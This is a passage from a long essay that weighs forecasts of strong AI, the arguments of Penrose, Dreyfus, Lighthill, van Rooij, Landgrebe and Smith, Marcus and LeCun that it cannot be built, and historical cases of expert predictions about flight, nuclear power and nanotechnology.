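Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could ever detect such a habit, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, luck would affect them almost equally, and about 800 questions would be enough to detect it. The cautious forecaster would expect eight of the events to happen, and only about four would. The difficulty is that nobody has 800 settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

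They also make a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a number nobody can explain is not a reason, even if it happens to be accurate.

All of this applies less strongly to AGI, which should have measurable milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast milestones and that success at this is evidence of skill, but they object to the definitions used. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

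### What refusing to forecast implies

People who refuse to give a probability usually still make predictions. Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, points out that everyone makes claims about the future and that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of calling AI risk "negligible". That is unfair, since they recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk was so hard to estimate.

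Stating probabilities as numbers makes mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the first estimate should have been at least ten times as high. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the imaginary person had only said "very unlikely".

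Doing nothing while experts disagree is also a decision. 80,000 Hours asks what passengers should do if 30% of experts say their plane will explode and 70% say it won't. Few people would treat that disagreement as a reason to board. Karnofsky likewise objects to waiting for a mature field, because it may arrive too late if AGI comes soon. He adds that if everyone ignored ideas without expert consensus, it is hard to see how any new idea could gain acceptance.

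Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would prepare for it without seeing evidence. The plane example works only if the experts' warnings are at least somewhat credible. But even if every expert's predicted date is worthless, there is more reason to take AGI seriously than the alien landing, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible and companies are spending enormous sums to build it.

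Someone who doubts all the experts should also doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is far away. Karnofsky believed that no field of experts on the question existed, and still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, leaving about a third for later or never.

But ignorance alone does not produce those numbers. Suppose someone knows only that AGI is between 1 and 1,000 years away. If they treat every year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is about 0.9%. If they instead treat the ranges 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely, the chance is 33%. Both are reasonable ways of saying "I don't know", so choosing between them takes some evidence about technology, however weak.

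Some of that evidence now comes from scored forecasts about AI, which show that some people predict it better than others. 80,000 Hours judged that company leaders had been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. Success at short-range forecasts may not carry over to AGI, but repeated failure is a clearer reason for distrust. Hickman argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the technology as hype. The same should apply to people who keep announcing breakthroughs that do not come.

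## Arguments that strong AI cannot be built

A proof that strong AI is impossible would remove the need to choose between practitioners, forecasters and sceptics. Searle's Chinese room argument concerns whether a machine would have a mind, not what it could do, so it is not such a proof. Other critics have argued that machines can never perform as well as people, and some have used mathematical arguments to support this claim.

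### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so mechanical that a computer could list every theorem that follows from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence *G* which means, in effect, that *F* cannot prove *G*. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

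The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. The statements a computer can prove are the theorems of some formal system, so there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the mathematician is not that computer, or any other. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who later won a Nobel Prize, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain uses some undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

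The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that *F* can prove that too. To know that *G* is true, the mathematician would also have to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody could know this about a system complicated enough to describe a mathematician's own reasoning, and people's beliefs often contradict each other anyway. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than he is.

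Penrose was highly qualified in mathematics and physics, but the mistake in his argument is one of logic, and most logicians who have examined the argument reject it. Even if it were sound, it would apply only to ordinary computers. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose left open whether thinking is some other kind of computation, so an artificial device that used the same physics as the brain might still think. The abilities of AI in late 2026 do not affect the argument, because a machine can solve a famous open problem without establishing its own consistency, but they show that a great deal of mathematics lies within whatever limit Gödel's theorem sets.

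### Dreyfus on skill and context

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher who specialised in Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and had never built an AI system. He attacked the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and again in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

AI programs of the time mostly applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus argued that skilled people rely instead on bodily skill and a general sense of what is going on. An experienced driver, for example, sees at once what matters in a situation without consulting rules. In his view, nobody can write this background down, because every rule needs further rules about when to apply it. "Stop at a red light" has exceptions for a broken signal and for a police officer who waves traffic through, and those exceptions have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded that programs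 would fail wherever context matters.

The argument depends on the inference that if nobody can write a skill down as rules, no computer can have it. But a programmer can write rules for adjusting a neural network's connections in response to examples, and the network can then acquire a skill that nobody has described. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for arithmetic and learning, not for the skill itself.

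Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Programs built from hand-written rules never acquired common sense, despite decades of work. Dreyfus, an outsider who had thought carefully about human skill, judged the prospects of the field's methods better than many of the people building the programs.

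Dreyfus was wrong about some specific limits. He thought digital programs could not translate between natural languages or recognize distorted patterns, but computers now do both routinely. In 1965 he mocked the state of computer chess, reporting that a ten-year-old had beaten one program. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not predicted what later ones would do.

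In a 1992 edition of the book, Dreyfus accepted that much of his original criticism did not apply to neural networks. He still doubted that they could generalise as people do without a similar body and similar needs. By late 2026, AI had exceeded the specific limits he set on language and perception. This does not refute his case against hand-written rules, because the successes came from learning. His later doubt now looks weak for office work, which AI systems without bodies increasingly do, but the question remains open for physical trades.

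### Lighthill on combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill was also an outsider. He was an expert on fluid dynamics who held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge, and the British research council that funded AI asked him for an independent assessment. In his 1973 report, he argued that AI's methods worked on toy problems but would not scale up to realistic ones. The first withdrawal of British funding came after the report.

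Lighthill's main reason was combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by searching through possible sequences of actions, the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead five moves for each side means examining 35<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, sequences. At a million a second, this would take almost 90 years. Lighthill thought that programs avoided the explosion only when people supplied knowledge about a narrow problem, which doesn't help in building a general-purpose machine.

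John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work was about avoiding it. He was right, but researchers had largely devised their shortcuts by hand, as Lighthill had said. Programs that learned the shortcuts themselves later provided a better answer. If a program can tell which six moves are worth considering at each step, it has to search only 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, sequences, which takes a minute. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves in roughly this way.

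Lighthill was right that the general programs of the 1970s would not scale, and computers still cannot search every possibility in a realistic problem. But AI systems in late 2026 write software, draft contracts and prove theorems without separate hand-made shortcuts for each task, which refutes his view that only people could supply the guidance to narrow the search.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

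*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more precise argument about scaling. It claims to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data takes an unrealistic amount of time. Its six authors work in cognitive science, computer science, logic and philosophy, so they cover more of the question than most critics. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that strong AI is possible in principle, but argue that nobody can build it in practice.

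They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data come from a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and a human behaviour. The situations are strings of *n* bits. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, such that

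Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like. A program that chose at random would succeed 1% of the time, and *A* has to do only slightly better. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as *n* grows, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Ingenia need only find such a program with a probability that is not negligible.

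Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues relate it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must determine which is true.

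Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard under randomized reductions. This means that a fast method for solving it would provide a fast randomized method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

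1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test each program it produces on new samples.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect short program exists, the learning method will find a program that does better than chance. Otherwise, there is no such program to find. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual assumption is right.

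*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the mistake in the second step. *D* first stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but then for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

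Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that programs can already do. Nothing in it depends on human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images, and conclude that no program can learn to label them, although a neural network did so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

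NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it does not by itself show that human behaviour is unlearnable. Sudoku is NP-hard if the grid can be any size, but a laptop can solve a newspaper puzzle instantly. Someone would also have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and it has a lot of structure that those cases may lack. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others, and a method whose biases suit the data can succeed where a blind search would fail.

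The hard cases in Hirahara's proof are especially artificial. Their labels follow a simple kind of algebraic rule, and Hirahara notes that a standard technique easily finds a rule that fits. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit. An engineer with enough memory to store the longer rule would have no trouble with these cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid that problem by using cryptography, which provides patterns that are hard to learn however much memory the learner has. They could then argue that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the steps they write down. If the data leave out both those steps and a secret key, the task may be impossible, but a person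 could not do it either.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds that a physical process has already produced human intelligence. If producing it were intractable, either the usual assumption about NP is wrong or life on Earth was astronomically lucky. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no feasible process can produce intelligence, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

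The theorem is about all distributions, so AI's abilities are not evidence against it. But van Rooij and colleagues also concluded that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the formula. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance on almost every subject, so that conclusion is false for at least one very broad kind of human behaviour. The researchers' claim that nobody has proved AGI inevitable is better supported, and Guerzhoy agrees with it.

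### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, which is the most sweeping recent claim against it. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who also holds professorships in computer science and neurology. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and has a background in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and bioinformatics, according to the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022).

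*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out other writers' argument against AGI. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its behaviour depends on context and on its whole history. They conclude that AGI is impossible because nobody can model such a system adequately.

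The latest version of the argument, in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), is based on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their money shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If each player starts with $100, after 100 rounds the expected amount is about $13,000, while the median player has about 50 cents.

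Machine learning relies on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike those in the past, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

This is a real problem for machine learning, but it does not show that strong AI is impossible. The gamble is simpler than a real complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, but it is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Non-ergodicity alone therefore cannot make a system impossible to model. People also learn, usually successfully, from a past that never quite repeats itself, though they have no guarantee that this will work.

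Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, makes two further objections. Landgrebe and Smith mostly show that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, and then conclude that no mathematics could. They offer no proof comparable to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That may be true, but the invention of calculus shows that revolutions in mathematics can happen. Landgrebe and Smith's book supports the claim that no such revolution is possible by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which is an appeal to authority.

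Rapaport also objects that AGI does not need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car can match them without the reliability of a mathematical proof. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison helps their critics, since forecasts are very useful despite being partial.

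Landgrebe and Smith also answer Deutsch's argument that a computer could emulate a brain because brains are physical. They say an exact simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. But they add that they do not claim the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable even with that information. This concedes most of Deutsch's argument that strong AI is possible in principle. An emulation also probably would not need the exact state of every particle, because a night's sleep rearranges enormous numbers of them and the person stays intelligent.

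Landgrebe and Smith have made one claim that events could test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI requires the ability to hold a conversation on an open-ended range of topics, and that no machine could master this. One of their three "insurmountable hurdles" was that human dialogue varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data. AI systems now converse fluently on almost any subject, so this hurdle was not insurmountable. They can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but that standard is now much harder to distinguish from perfection.

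In 2026 they argued instead that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which would inflate scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. Those flaws would make scores too low, so they are a reason to distrust the benchmark but not to think less of the models.

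Memorisation also cannot explain solutions to open problems, because there were no answers to memorise. AI's abilities in late 2026 therefore refute the specific prediction about training data and weaken the criticism of benchmarks. They have no bearing on the claim that a complete model of the brain is out of reach. That claim may be true, but it does not show that strong AI is impossible.

### Marcus and LeCun on present methods

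Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, like many researchers, think that strong AI is possible but that large language models alone will not achieve it. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language and later founded an AI company. LeCun helped invent the neural networks that made computers good at recognising images.

Marcus argues that neural networks learn statistical patterns and have no reliable way to represent abstract rules or keep track of facts about individual things. In his view, this is why they fail on unfamiliar cases and make things up, and he doubts that more data and computing power will fix this. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thirsty person has absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and was now dead. In his March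 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus recommended combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

Later models easily answer questions like the one about grape juice, and progress since 2022 has been so fast that the essay's title was wrong about a wall. That progress has not refuted the essay's claim that neural networks need other tools. As of late 2026, leading systems write and run ordinary computer programs, and some check their mathematics with software that verifies proofs. Marcus regards such combinations as support for his view, while others point out that a neural network still decides what to write.

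Marcus also offered a bet in 2022 that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has made the clearest progress on the last task. Few human programmers could write that much code without bugs, and the kitchen task requires a capable robot.

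LeCun objects that people learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it, and that text contains too little of this knowledge. In a 2022 paper, he proposed systems that learn a "world model", an internal model for predicting what will happen next. Guerzhoy interprets the objection as a claim about what language models can learn from text, because a large enough network could in principle represent a world model.

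In a January 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of an object resting on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

He has also argued mathematically that a language model's answer is less likely to stay correct the longer it gets. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* at 0.1%, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Newer models often notice and correct their mistakes,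 and they finish software jobs that require many thousands of tokens. This refutes the argument as a general limit, though errors still accumulate in very long tasks.

LeCun's broader claim, that strong AI needs world models learned from more than text, is still open. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that would build such models, so his alternative will be tested. The methods he and Marcus criticised in 2022 have changed. Developers now train models on images and video as well as text, and reward them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. If strong AI arrives, the critics and their opponents could still disagree about whether it grew out of the methods criticised in 2022 or needed something more.

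## How expert verdicts on earlier technologies turned out

People who expect strong AI like to quote eminent scientists who dismissed aeroplanes or nuclear power shortly before someone built them. The scientists' original statements were often more careful than the quotations, and their reasons show what went wrong better than their conclusions do.

### Newcomb on flying machines

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that larger flying machines would be harder to get off the ground, because doubling every dimension makes a machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He therefore expected the first machine to fly to be the smallest, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force".

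Newcomb went further in an essay of October 1903, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He thought it had been demonstrated as fully as any physical fact could be that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances. He also asked how a pilot who stayed up only by moving fast could ever stop. The Wright brothers flew about eight weeks after the essay appeared.

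The law of scale is correct, but it doesn't imply what Newcomb thought. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can carry its extra weight by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. That takes a more powerful engine for its weight, which is a disadvantage but not a prohibitive one. Newcomb himself had explained earlier in the same essay that speed increases lift. The law also applies only if the larger machine is an exact enlargement of the smaller one, and Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design. Newcomb accepted this, but asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand tiny flyers. The Wrights kept the weight down by stretching cloth over a light, braced wooden frame.

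Newcomb's 1901 article also omitted the best available evidence. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. According to *Chanute Experiments*, an account by the American glider builder Octave Chanute, Lilienthal showed that curved wings gave three to seven times as much support as flat ones at small angles.

Newcomb, whom people now quote as an example of a mistaken expert, was an expert on the motions of the planets. People who had built flying machines were more hopeful. Samuel Langley flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896 and afterwards announced that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" (reprinted in Library of America, 2013). But his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would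 not fly for fifty years. The builders were right that flight was possible, but poor judges of when it would come and who would manage it.

Newcomb's "demonstration" had become a standard example of a bad prediction by 1911, when Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reported a flight of more than a thousand miles.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi on the chain reaction

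In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Reports of the speech differ. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that applied only to the means and knowledge available at the time. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, left out that qualification. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times of Rutherford's native New Zealand, reported that experiments had "proved" such hopes to be moonshine. In another account, Rutherford added that he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy commercially.

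Rutherford had a good reason to doubt that splitting atoms could be a practical source of energy. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton needs a million electronvolts, the experiment uses about six million times as much energy as it releases.

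Many leading physicists agreed with him. Isidor Rabi did so at the time, Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr thought in 1936 that the goal was becoming more remote as knowledge advanced. Others were more hopeful. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said the problem would be solved if someone found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons.

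The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had not yet worked on atomic nuclei, had already had the same idea. He read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper, and the idea occurred to him soon afterwards as he crossed a street. If a neutron splits an atom, which releases two neutrons, and each of these splits another atom in the same way, the number of splits doubles at every step. The 80th step alone splits about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction supplies its own neutrons, so nobody has to aim particles at the atoms, and Rutherford's objection no longer applies.

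Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. He first suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was wrong. His experiments on indium also failed. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he then gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron.

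Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and immediately saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, had thought of it too, but his first response to Szilard's worry about bombs was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi led the team that achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942.

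According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013), Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. This account omits five years of searching among the wrong elements. Szilard was right about the mechanism when most of his seniors saw no way to do it, but his confidence was a poor guide to how close the idea was to working, since he abandoned it in the same month that the missing fact was discovered.

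The cautious version of Rutherford's verdict, which covered only the methods then known, was true. Nobody has ever run a power station by firing protons at lithium. By January 1936 he had also said publicly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them with little energy. But a verdict about known methods implies very little about the next ten years, and readers of the Otago Daily Times could not tell from its report that his verdict was limited to them.

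### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistakes like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke's main example was Newcomb. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples included Rutherford.

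Clarke also counted Vannevar Bush among the failures of nerve. Bush, an electrical engineer, had directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city was impossible and would remain so for many years. He said he wished the public would leave such rockets out of their thinking.

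Existing rockets gave Bush's view some support. The German V-2 could carry about a ton for 200 miles, but the first atomic bombs weighed more than four tons. A missile that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory fired in December 1944 had a range of 11 miles, according to *In War and Peace* (2002), the memoir of the engineer Guyford Stever. But other specialists were already considering much longer ranges. *Where We Stand*, a 1945 report by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, included a figure of a 6,000-mile rocket.

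The Soviet Union first flew a missile over intercontinental range in August 1957, less than twelve years after Bush spoke. Hydrogen bombs had helped, because they were far more powerful for their weight and did not have to land as close to the target. Bush made both of the mistakes Clarke described. He underrated what engineers could do with known rocketry, and he did not allow for a better bomb. Whether his forecast was wrong depends partly on whether twelve years counts as the "many years" he predicted. His advice to stop thinking about such missiles was worse. The US Air Force did not make them a high priority until 1954.

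Clarke's distinction is useful to someone who has to judge an expert's verdict today. A reader with some physics could have spotted Newcomb's failure of nerve in 1903, because everything needed to correct it was in print. Nobody could have pointed to the fact Rutherford lacked. A listener could at most have asked whether he had ruled out every method or just the ones he knew. People can usually identify a failure of imagination only in hindsight, and the supporters of any failed idea can say that its critics lack imagination.

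### When the sceptics were right

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and the distinguished electrochemist Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than chemical reactions could explain.

Most nuclear physicists did not believe Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion. Fusing deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in heavy water, normally releases neutrons. Each watt of heat from this reaction should come with more than 800 billion neutrons a second, so the heat they reported should have meant a lethal dose of radiation for anyone nearby. Several major laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence for a new nuclear process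 unpersuasive. A Google-funded team investigated again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

The critics of cold fusion in 1989 made a specific prediction, that fusion would produce neutrons, which anyone with a detector could check within weeks. Fleischmann and Pons were also chemists making a claim about nuclear physics, so they were closer to Ballantyne's trespassers than their critics were. Many people compared the critics with earlier doubters, and a supporter could have quoted Rutherford's moonshine remark, but the comparison was misleading for these two reasons.

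Sceptics were also right about nuclear-powered aircraft. The United States began work on them in 1946, hoping for bombers that could stay in the air for days. Engineers succeeded in running jet engines on reactor power on the ground. But shielding the crew from radiation takes many tons of material, and a crash would scatter the reactor's contents. A bomber carried a working reactor on test flights in the 1950s without using it for propulsion. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after about fifteen years and a billion dollars, because the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote. The sceptics could be right without showing that the machine was impossible, because it would have been heavier, more dangerous and less useful than an ordinary bomber.

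Fusion power's enthusiasts may be right that it is feasible, but they were badly wrong about when it would arrive. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, a colleague of Rutherford who had helped split lithium, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion, but his laboratory had to withdraw the claim within months.

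No experiment released more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel until December 2022, when one released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 delivered. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The sun shows that fusion works, just as the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but the sun's example did not help predict how long engineers would take.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

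The dispute over molecular assemblers is the closest parallel to the one over strong AI, because a distinguished practitioner disagreed with an outsider who had a detailed argument. The outsider, Eric Drexler, had used exploratory engineering to argue that assemblers could build products by positioning molecules. Richard Smalley of Rice University, who worked on carbon nanotubes and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought Drexler's assemblers could never exist.

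Chemists had raised similar objections earlier. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) reported that chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised Drexler's drawings. Robert Silby objected that molecules bend and vibrate, so they are not rigid parts. Rick Danheiser said that some of the structures could not exist, though he welcomed the interest Drexler had brought to chemistry. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, since lone atoms stick to almost anything, but might not have enough energy to release it.

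Drexler replied that assemblers would not usually handle single atoms. They would bring reactive molecules together to within a tenth of a nanometre, and the molecules would then undergo ordinary chemical reactions. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested literal atom-by-atom construction. He also thought that chemists, as scientists, looked at what they could already study, while engineers looked at what people could build in the future.

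Smalley made the best-known objections in Scientific American in September 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine must control every atom near it, and that each of those atoms would need its own "finger". The fingers are also made of atoms, so there is no room for that many in a space about a nanometre across. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom being moved would bond to the finger and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as concluding that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

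The two men then exchanged four letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters to readers of a chemists' magazine. Drexler opened by calling the fingers a straw man. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells) position molecules precisely without holding every atom, and that his proposed assemblers did not need fingers either.

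Smalley took this as a concession that fingers would not work, and asked what Drexler would use instead. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys. Living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that worked without water, he was relying on chemistry nobody had discovered, and Smalley asked him to describe it.

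Drexler replied that his factories would use computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices to join small parts into larger ones, without enzymes, cells or swarms of tiny robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. A machine that controlled their positions could keep unwanted molecules apart and press the right ones together in the best alignment. With suitable molecules, he calculated, it could perform a million or more reactions a second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Researchers could begin with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, and use those to build machines with more control.

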